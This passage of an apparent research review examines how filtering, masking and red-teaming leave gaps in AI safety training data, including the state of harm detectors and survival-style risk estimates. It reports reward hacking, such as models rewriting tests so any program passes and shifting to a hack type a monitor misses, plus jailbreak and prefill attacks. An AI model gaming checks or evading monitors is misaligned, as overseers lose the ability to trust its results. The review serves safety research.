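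These experiments measured accuracy on mathematics and number puzzles, so they don't show how masking affects harmful behaviour, but the same incentive could apply. If a developer masks every overlong response, a harmful guide that runs past the limit receives no safety penalty. Training then wouldn't directly discourage the policy from writing such guides.

*DAPO* also discards whole groups of responses. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, so the software samples other prompts until the batch is full. This mainly saves computing time in mathematics, but in safety training it would drop prompts that the policy always answers harmfully as well as those it always answers safely. The policy would learn nothing from the harmful groups under GRPO anyway, but a developer who later trains a reward model on the saved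 batches would lose some of the worst examples.

*DAPO* samples a group of 16 responses per prompt, so rare harm seldom appears in a group. If 1% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, about 15% of groups will contain at least one harmful response. If 0.1% are harmful, 1.6% of groups will contain one, and the other 98.4% will contain no evidence that the prompt is dangerous.

### Throwing away the bad episodes

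Developers also discard complete responses because they are bad. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses, a filter keeps the good ones, and the developer trains the model on those. Most of the recent experiments on this are about reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might rewrite the tests so that any program passes. Reward hacking is often less serious than the harms a safety classifier looks for, but researchers can build tasks in which they know exactly which responses are hacks.

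Two studies found that filtering worked well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every hacking response from the examples used to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the task still allowed it. The filter relied on knowing which responses were truly hacks, and developers rarely have that information for real harms. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used a learned detector instead. It took a model that had begun to hack, kept responses with correct final answers, removed those the detector flagged, and trained the model on the rest. Hacking fell and true performance improved.

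Removing bad answers from training data doesn't always remove the tendency behind them. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, collected answers to programming problems under instructions that encouraged hacking. They chose answers without hacks from ten attempts at each problem, removed any remaining hacks, and trained models on what was left, without the encouraging instructions. After this training, GPT-4o hacked more often than before. The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers checked many of them by hand.

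The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The filter checked only whether the final program was a hack, so training also reinforced thinking about the tests. The effect depended on the model, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, did so less after this training. But every model hacked more after this training than after training on the same answers with the instructions that encouraged hacking left in.

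Filtering during reinforcement learning is harder because the policy keeps producing new responses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a model could still learn to hack its reward when they dropped the responses a monitor had flagged.

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to a programming problem. Four are correct, eight are wrong and four are hacks. Correct responses and hacks both get a reward of 1, and wrong ones get 0. A monitor catches three of the hacks.

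| Response | Reward minus mean, caught hacks discarded | Reward minus mean, caught hacks given −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.62 | +0.88 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.13 |
| Hack the monitor missed | +0.62 | +0.88 |
| Hack the monitor caught | no effect | −1.13 |

When the developer discards the caught hacks, training doesn't directly discourage them, and it reinforces the missed hack as much as a correct answer. Penalizing the caught hacks discourages them, but it also lowers the group's mean reward, so training reinforces the missed hack more strongly than if the caught hacks had been discarded.

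In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles with a monitor that caught only one type of hack, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. After training with a penalty for that hack, the model never used it. Instead, it removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its responses, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. A developer who relied on the monitor might have concluded that the model had stopped hacking altogether.

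The researchers' own method keeps the flagged responses. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Ordinary responses train both sets, while flagged responses train only the second, which the developer deletes at the end. Flagging a response doesn't change its reward, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. The researchers also trained the first set on a separate programming task where hacking was impossible. Hacking of every type fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. Training only the second set on flagged responses confined the hacking to that set. When the researchers instead trained both sets on every response and then deleted the second, the model still hacked about 22% of the time. A pipeline that deleted flagged responses could not use this method.

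### Unsafe answers in preference data

A reward model that learns from comparisons can only learn about the kinds of response that appear in them. The usual model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of b − score of a))

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose a developer collects comparisons for a request to break into a hospital's network, but the policy always refuses. Every comparison is then between two refusals. Raters prefer the friendlier and more detailed one, so the reward model may learn to favor friendliness and detail. No comparison includes working attack code, so these data can't teach the reward model to score such code below a refusal. Training on other requests may teach it to do so, but the reward model might also give friendly, detailed attack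 instructions a high score.

Some developers deliberately generate the missing unsafe examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes safety comparisons that pair a safe response with an unsafe one for each harmful prompt, with the safe one always labelled as better. To get the unsafe responses, the developers used jailbreak templates, or prompted models directly and used a moderation classifier to pick out harmful outputs. They used five open models for variety. But a harmful output that the classifier missed would not be selected as an unsafe example, so the reward model could learn to miss the same kinds of harm.

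Reward models can miss harm even when their training data includes harmful responses, if raters judge those responses by other qualities. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between medical answers with separate ratings of their harmlessness. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by preference, but its answers failed 18% of their harmlessness ratings. If such preferences were used to train a reward model, they would often mark a harmful answer as the better one. The models did not all answer the same mix of questions, so the results are a poor guide to which model is safest.

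*SAFER* (2025) reports that corrupting a small fraction of a reward model's safety comparisons markedly reduced its accuracy on safety tests, while removing a small number of unreliable ones improved it. So discarding examples can help when their labels are wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a method that searches for responses a reward model scores wrongly, such as a good answer that scores below a bad one, and then retrains the model on them. This can fix errors close to the known examples, but the search starts from examples in two public safety datasets, so it may not find kinds of harm that those datasets leave out.

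Reward models can do well on harms that developers already know about. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B was correct about 95% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test. That figure doesn't show how well the model would judge kinds of unsafe answers that were absent from its training comparisons.

No published experiment appears to test this directly. A researcher could remove every comparison involving one type of harm, such as cyberattacks, train a reward model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the missing type. Comparing it with a second reward model, trained after removing the same number of comparisons at random, would show how much of any drop in accuracy came from missing that type of harm and how much from having less data. Training a policy against each reward model would then show whether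 the policy learned to produce the missing harm, as the Road Runner agent did when it found the corner.

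## What happens when harmful text is filtered out before training?

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Guard models and reward models usually start from a pretrained language model. Removing harmful text before pretraining can therefore weaken a detector even when its labelled examples are complete, because the detector may lack the background knowledge needed to interpret them.

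According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), developers mostly filter pretraining data with simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, reports that they most often target hateful or toxic language and sexual content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work.

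### Toxicity filters make toxicity harder to detect

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how toxicity filters affect detection. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. They scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier that detects insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups, and removed the documents above a chosen score. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

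Before testing detection, they fine-tuned every model on the same labelled collections of hateful and offensive text. Any consistent difference between the models must therefore come from pretraining. The table gives the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole collection.

| Documents removed | Share of text left | Toxicity identification | Toxic text generated |
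|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. With the strictest filter, the score on the fourth round of DynaHate, whose examples people wrote to fool classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, so a developer who tested only on ToxiGen would have seen almost no loss.

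The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, so the model might have done worse because it had less to learn from. Other results count against that explanation. A filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, yet toxicity identification rose by 1.8%. In a second corpus, removing the academic papers (13% of the text) made no difference, while removing the books (7%), which contained the most toxic language of any source, lowered identification by 1.3%.

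The inverse filter gave the best score on all four detection tests, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to developers who want good toxicity detection. But its advantage may be partly chance, because the two sets of scores they report for the model trained on all of C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The drop of 8.6 points on DynaHate is much too large to explain by chance.

### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

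In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it, so the training data did not shrink. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

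The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it identified toxic statements from ToxiGen. The models were not fine-tuned for the task and were given only four worked examples in the prompt. The model trained on the most 4chan text was also trained on more text in total, 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

The researchers then looked for the concept of toxicity inside the models. They trained a linear probe on each attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on data with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on data with none, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with highly accurate probes.

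Their explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so some concepts must share directions in its activations. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other concept's direction, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another one. A probe for a heavily entangled concept also reacts to concepts with similar directions. For example, a model trained on little abusive text might represent abuse along nearly the same direction as slang, and a detector built on that model would confuse the two.

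Li, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions. They made some concepts rare in its training data. The rare concepts were more entangled than the others, but became much less so as the researchers added examples of them. The experiment supports the explanation, but its concepts were artificial sequences of symbols, which are very different from toxicity in a real model.

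A clearer representation also made toxicity easier to suppress. The researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. With a weak shift, the toxicity of the clean model's text on ToxiGen prompts fell from 41 to 36 on a 100-point scale, while that of the model trained with 10% 4chan text fell from 50 to 16. The shift had almost the same effect on how well each model predicted text in general. Beyond 10% 4chan text, suppression became less effective but detection kept improving, so the best corpus for a chatbot may differ from the best one for a detector.

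### Removing medicine

Toxicity depends largely on how people use common words, while a specialist subject such as pathogen research has its own vocabulary. Removing specialist text seems to affect recognition differently from removing toxic text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They chose it because models small enough for them to train show little real dangerous capability. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They compared three methods:

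- **Document filtering** drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves the medical tokens in place for the model to read, but doesn't train it to predict them.
- **Token removal** replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal was the most thorough method. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text so badly that an ordinary model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. With document filtering, an ordinary model needed about one thirtieth of the compute to match the filtered model. Filtering whole documents is imprecise because about 77% of the pages contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of pages.

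When Rathi and Radford asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with document filtering gave a muddled answer about contaminated food. The answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Yet the filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model to separate medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on an unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

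Within medicine, probes that had to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers were substantially less accurate for models with token filtering than for the unfiltered model. Document filtering lowered accuracy less, probably because the pages it kept still contained many medical tokens.

Rathi and Radford also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

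| Filtering method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more frequent than refusals of ordinary questions | Frequent |

Document filtering had a smaller negative effect when the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of written text, so the form of the refusal may explain part of filtering's poor result.

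### Unseen words and familiar words

These results seem to contradict the work on toxicity, where less exposure led to worse recognition, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ. A model that has never read about catheters or antibiotics can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words, without understanding them. Toxic language can't be detected this way because its words are often familiar from harmless text. A model trained on filtered text has seen the word "vermin" many times in advice on pest control, so it has to understand how the speaker is using the word to recognise it as an insult to an ethnic group.

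The neurology test supports this account, because a model that recognises medicine mainly by its unfamiliarity should be poor at telling two unfamiliar medical subjects apart. The refusal results also fit. Token removal produced the most accurate refusals, and it gives the sharpest contrast between seen and unseen words. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input, and document filtering leaves many of them in the remaining pages.

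Another of their results suggests that a model can learn to recognise a whole subject from little exposure to it. While developing the classifier that finds medical tokens, they tried pretraining its base model on a corpus that was half medical papers. The classifier's F1 score barely changed, rising from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of texts and falling from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The original corpus already contained some medical text, which seems to have been enough.

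If the same holds for dangerous subjects, a detector built on a filtered model could still identify messages about pathogens, but it would have difficulty distinguishing a vaccine protocol from instructions for making a virus more contagious. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 messages about pathogens, of which 20 are dangerous. A detector that recognises only the subject must either flag all 1,000, in which case 98% of its alarms are false, or let all 20 dangerous messages through. The same detector would get a perfect score on a test that mixed the 20 dangerous messages with 980 about cooking and holidays. A test must include harmless messages about the same subject to reveal the problem.

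This prediction is inferred from experiments that used medical text as a stand-in for harmful text. Rathi and Radford did not build a harm detector, and they ran the neurology test only on models of 61 million parameters, the smallest in their main experiments. Larger models might recover the ability to draw distinctions within a removed subject, as they did the ability to recognize the subject as a whole.

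A developer can avoid the problem by building the guard on an unfiltered model, even if the chatbot it protects is filtered. That isn't possible for a guard like Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which reads the protected model's activations. If filtering the pretraining data has made the activations for harmful and harmless text more alike, the probe has less information to tell them apart.

### Removing knowledge and removing behaviour

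Filtering is much better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at improving its behavior. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they couldn't see a list of possible answers, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

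The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. This helps a company that publishes its model's weights, but it could be a problem for a team that wants to turn the same model into a detector. The team would also have to teach the model the missing subject, and a few thousand labelled examples might not be enough.

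However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker could exploit this by connecting the model to a search engine. A safety team might use the same ability by giving a guard model reference material with each message, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

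O'Brien and colleagues contrast their success with less encouraging results for toxic and generally harmful text. When they fine-tuned models that another group had trained on text filtered and rewritten for safety, these models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise facts, such as how to modify a virus, come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can acquire them from almost anywhere. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits Rathi and Radford's results as well as the work on toxicity.

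It also helps explain why adding text can change behaviour when removing text does not. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding more writing about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data substantially reduced a model's misaligned actions.

A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), using an invented world of drugs and their effects. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. Statements that started from the harm, such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counted as dangerous, because a poisoner could use them to choose a drug.

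Researchers removed every dangerous statement from the pretraining text and then taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. It still named a harmful drug in 31% of attacks that supplied the opening of its answer, and in 43% of attacks after further fine-tuning on harmless material. The model had learned which effects each drug has, and could use that to work out which drug causes a given effect. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

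A filtered corpus can therefore give a detector no examples of a harm that models trained on that corpus can still produce. This gap resembles the loss of overlap that a perfect monitor causes, but it starts before the model has produced anything.

### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

Li, Tang and colleagues propose keeping unsafe text and labelling it. They split each pretraining document into passages of at most about 100 words, used a small version of Qwen3Guard to label the safety of each passage, and inserted the label directly after the passage. The model trained on this text therefore learned to predict safety labels along with ordinary language.

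They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens prepared in this way and compared it with a model that saw such verdicts only in the later, much smaller stage of fine-tuning. The first model caught 91% of unsafe responses and the second caught 80%. The first also raised more false alarms, with 94.9% of its flags correct compared with 97.8% of the second's.

The comparison favours teaching a model about harm early, but the first model was trained on far more verdicts as well as earlier ones, and either difference could explain its advantage. All the verdicts came from one guard, so the model may also have learned that guard's mistakes. The benefit may also be smaller for large models. In tests on models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those trained on verdicts only during fine-tuning improved quickly with size, but never fully caught up with those trained on them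 earlier.

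## What do red-teaming records leave out?

A developer with too few harmful examples can collect more through red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a model behave harmfully. Developers use the results to measure the model's safety and to train harm detectors. Red-teaming fills some of the gaps that refusals and filters leave, but its records have gaps too, because every tester stops at some point.

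We can treat the number of tries until the model first fails as a waiting time, T. A try might be another turn in a conversation, a fresh response to the same prompt or a new plan of attack. Let C be the number of tries after which the tester stops. The log records the smaller of T and C, and whether the model had failed by then. An attempt is censored if the model hadn't failed when the tester stopped.

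### How attempts end

| Rule | What goes missing | Is the gap informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Failures that would have come later | No, if the tester sets the budget beforehand |
| Stop at the first success | Later failures, which may be worse | Not for the time to the first failure, but yes for how often the model fails |
| Give up when the model seems firm | Failures that persistence would have produced | Usually |
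| Keep only successes | All failed attempts, and their number | Yes, since the outcome alone decides what stays |
| Let testers choose topics | Failures on topics that nobody tried | Yes, if the choice is related to where the model is weak |

If a red team stops testing a prompt at its first harmful response, its log shows exactly how many attempts that took but makes failure rates easy to misread. Suppose one prompt produces harm in half of all responses and another in 1%. The first harmful response takes two attempts on average for the first prompt and 100 for the second, so the log will contain about 102 responses, two of them harmful. That is a rate of about 2%, while the average risk of the two prompts is 25.5%. A detector trained on the log gets one harmful example from each prompt, although the first prompt is 50 times as likely to produce harm.

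When testers give up on attempts that the model is resisting, the model usually looks weaker than it is. Suppose testers make 200 attempts, of which 100 have a 40% chance of succeeding at turn 5 and 100 have a 5% chance. If every tester persisted, 45 attempts would succeed, or 22.5%. But testers sense which attempts are going badly and abandon 80 of the less promising ones at turn 2. Of the remaining 120, 41 succeed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 34%, because it assumes that the abandoned attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. Counting the abandoned attempts as unsuccessful gives 41 in 200, or 20.5%, which is slightly too low.

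A red team that keeps only its successful attacks has truncated data and can't estimate the model's failure rate. Its log also lacks similar requests that the model handled safely, so a detector trained on it may learn to flag anything that sounds like an attack.

### Crowdworkers in 2022

Several of these rules shaped an early public dataset, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The Anthropic team had 324 US crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on 12 models, and suggested using the data to build harm classifiers. They asked for four turns per conversation but set no strict limit, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. Workers then rated each attack's success from 0 to 4. A low rating after two turns could mean that the worker had run out of ideas, lost interest or judged the model too hard to break.

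The pay scheme gave most workers a reason to end difficult conversations early. The 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned nothing extra for continuing when their attacks were failing. The other 17 earned $20 an hour. Comparing how long the two groups persisted would be a simple way to check whether pay affected when workers stopped.

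Workers also chose their own topics. To protect them, the instructions encouraged them to stay within their tolerance for risk, so the most disturbing subjects probably appear less often than they would in real misuse. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflects what those 50 thought of trying. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise the workers had, and a worker who knows no chemistry is unlikely to recognise a dangerous answer about it.

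The software added further selection by showing workers two responses per turn and asking which was more harmful. If each response has a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of two will be harmful 19% of the time, so the failure rate per turn overstates how often a user who sees one response would get a harmful one. Some of the models selected in the opposite direction. They generated 16 responses and showed only the two that a reward model scored as most harmless. Any harmful response that a worker saw from these models had therefore scored better with the reward model than the 14 the worker never saw.

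### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated red-teaming stops according to a written rule rather than the worker's judgement. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use software tools. One model breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, another leads the agent through them, and two more judge whether the agent has refused or completed a step. The attack succeeds only when the agent completes every step. The software tries up to ten plans of up to ten turns each and stops at the first success.

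Talokar and colleagues tested agents on 176 versions of 44 harmful tasks and scored how much of each task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100. Qwen3-Next scored 35 when it received the whole request at once, 68 with up to five plans and 73 with up to ten. A single-request test would have missed about half of the harmful work, while raising the limit from five plans to ten added little.

They analyse the number of plans until the first success with survival methods. If D(s) is the share of cases broken by plan s, they summarise the whole curve as

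D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Suppose two agents both fail in 60% of cases, so an ordinary success rate would be the same for both. If the first agent's failures all come on the first plan, its total is 6.0. If the second agent's failures all come on the tenth, its total is 0.6.

The fixed limit of ten plans doesn't bias this curve, but the turn limit means that the curve only measures success within ten turns. A plan that would have worked at turn 11 counts as one the agent resisted. The logs also contain at most one successful conversation per case, so a detector trained on them would learn from the first plan that worked but not from later ones that might have worked in different ways.

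### How much can a clean record rule out?

When a test finds no failures at all, the number of tries limits what anyone can conclude. If each response independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harm in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees n clean responses and no harmful ones can rule out harmful-response rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, where the 3 is −log 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. With 500 clean responses, that limit is 0.6%, so a model that answers a million similar requests a day could still give up to 6,000 harmful answers daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean responses.

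Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they took each model's single most likely response, then sampled 10,000 responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses |
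|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged the responses, and even rare errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. Its error rate on Olmo's responses must be lower than that. If errors are spread evenly, the rate is at most about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have produced a flag for more than 18% of requests. False alarms could therefore explain the high figures for the Llama models only if the judge erred much more often on their text.

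The wording of a request matters as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated risk of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Thousands of harmless responses to the original wording would not have revealed this risk. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, all about biosecurity, so this part of the study has no data on them.

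### Predicting the wait for each prompt

No team can collect three million responses to every prompt, so Davidov and colleagues predict how many responses it will take for a prompt to produce an unsafe one. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling. Their method gives each new prompt a lower bound on this number, aiming for at least 90% of new prompts to produce nothing unsafe before reaching their bound.

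Davidov and colleagues first train a network to estimate a prompt's risk p from its text. If responses are independent, the number needed for a probability τ of seeing an unsafe one is

q = log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For example, a prompt with a risk of one in 1,000 has a 10% chance of producing something unsafe within about 105 responses, so its bound should be close to 105.

The network can be wrong, so they check it on a separate calibration set. They give each prompt a budget C, generate responses until one is unsafe or the budget runs out, and record min(T, C). For each value of τ, they then estimate how many prompts fail too early:

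estimated share = (1/n) × the sum of w over prompts with C ≥ q that failed before q

w = 1 / P(C ≥ q, given the prompt)

Here n is the number of calibration prompts. A prompt counts only if its budget was large enough to check its predicted wait q. If the chance of that was one in four, the prompt counts four times, to represent similar prompts with smaller budgets. The researchers set the budgets, so they know these chances exactly. They choose the largest τ for which the estimated share is at most 10% at that τ and every smaller one, and use the corresponding q as the bound.

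They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true share of prompts that reach their bound safely is at least

90% − √[(2γ² + 5)/n × log(1/δ)]

where γ is the largest weight. Their main experiment used about 19,900 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 2. With δ at 5%, the theorem guarantees at least 85.6%. If the largest weight were 10, it would guarantee only about 72%. The theorem doesn't require an accurate network or independent responses, but a poor network can make the bounds too low to be useful.

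Large weights weaken the guarantee, so the researchers plan the budgets to keep the weights small. They give each prompt either all the responses needed to check its predicted wait or none, because a partial budget would be wasted. A prompt's chance of being tested is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses it needs. They therefore test a prompt that needs 400 responses half as often as one that needs 100, unless the total budget is large enough to test the 100-response prompt every time.

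They also cap the predicted waits. If the largest weight is 2, the cap is twice the average budget, so a team with an average budget of 100 responses per prompt can never certify a wait of more than 200 responses, however safe the prompt is.

### Budgets that react to the responses

The weights are correct only if the budget depends on the prompt and not on the responses. Suppose 1,000 prompts look alike, and 200 of them would produce something unsafe within 100 responses. If the team tests a random half for 100 responses each, it will find about 100 prompts that fail. Doubling that gives about 200 of the 1,000, which is the correct share of 20%.

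Now suppose the team starts on every prompt but abandons those whose early responses seem bland. It drops 600 of the 800 safe prompts and 50 of the 200 unsafe ones, leaving 350 prompts, of which 150 are unsafe. If the team weights each by 1,000/350, as though it had chosen them at random, it estimates that 43% of prompts are unsafe, when the true share is 20%. A team that abandoned prompts whose early responses looked alarming would underestimate the share.

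Stopping at the first unsafe response is still fine, because the team then knows how many attempts it took. A team that wants both the guarantee and the freedom to follow promising leads could run two separate sets of attempts and base its estimates only on the set with preset budgets.

### The test on 99,442 prompts

Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 half-sentences from a public collection, which produced about 30 million responses. With planned budgets, close to 90% of the test prompts reached their bounds safely at every budget tested, with little variation between runs. Bounds taken directly from the network were too cautious. Budgets drawn at random without regard to the prompt gave unreliable bounds when the average budget was small.

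Training the network took about 25 million of the 30 million responses, with 500 for each of half the prompts. Planned budgets reduce the number of responses only in the later calibration. A training prompt with no unsafe responses in 500 could still have a risk of up to 0.6% by the 3/n rule, so the network has to estimate lower risks from patterns across prompts.

The model is also very small, and completing half-sentences is very different from answering an attacker. The researchers used an automatic toxicity classifier to label responses as safe or unsafe, and treated its labels as correct. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, the method will assign long waits to the prompts that produce that harm.

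The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Coverage of 90% could mean 100% coverage for 80% of prompts and 50% for the other 20%, which might all concern one subject. The researchers warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and expecting 90% coverage among them. The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, but an attacker has no reason to meet that condition.

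### What counts as failure in a conversation?

Survival methods also suit conversations in which pressure builds over several turns, but the event they track isn't always harm. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a factual question, followed by up to eight challenges such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. A model "failed" when it first gave a wrong answer after starting with a correct one. The study's survival curves therefore show how long models keep giving correct answers and don't directly measure dangerous help.

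The researchers dropped every conversation in which the first answer was wrong. That makes sense for their question, but a safety team that copied the design would exclude every conversation in which the model was harmful from the start.

One paper found that abrupt changes from one user message to the next greatly raised the risk of failure, while a large total change appeared to protect the model. The second finding is doubtful. Conversations that last longer have more time to accumulate change, so their survival may explain some of the apparent protection. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change failed sooner, which is hard to reconcile with protection.

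Li, Krishnan and Padman turned one of their models into a warning system. In a test on 140 conversations, it raised an alarm before the failure in 76% of those that failed, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. But 63% of the test conversations failed. If only 1% did, as might happen with real harm, and the alarm rates stayed the same, about 4% of the conversations with an alarm would go on to fail.

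### Forecasting from near misses

Prompts that produce no harm in a test can still differ greatly in how close they came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a threshold ψ often falls in close to a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

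Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a risk of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on machine-written requests about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. The forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that sampled whole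 answers and searched them for a keyword.

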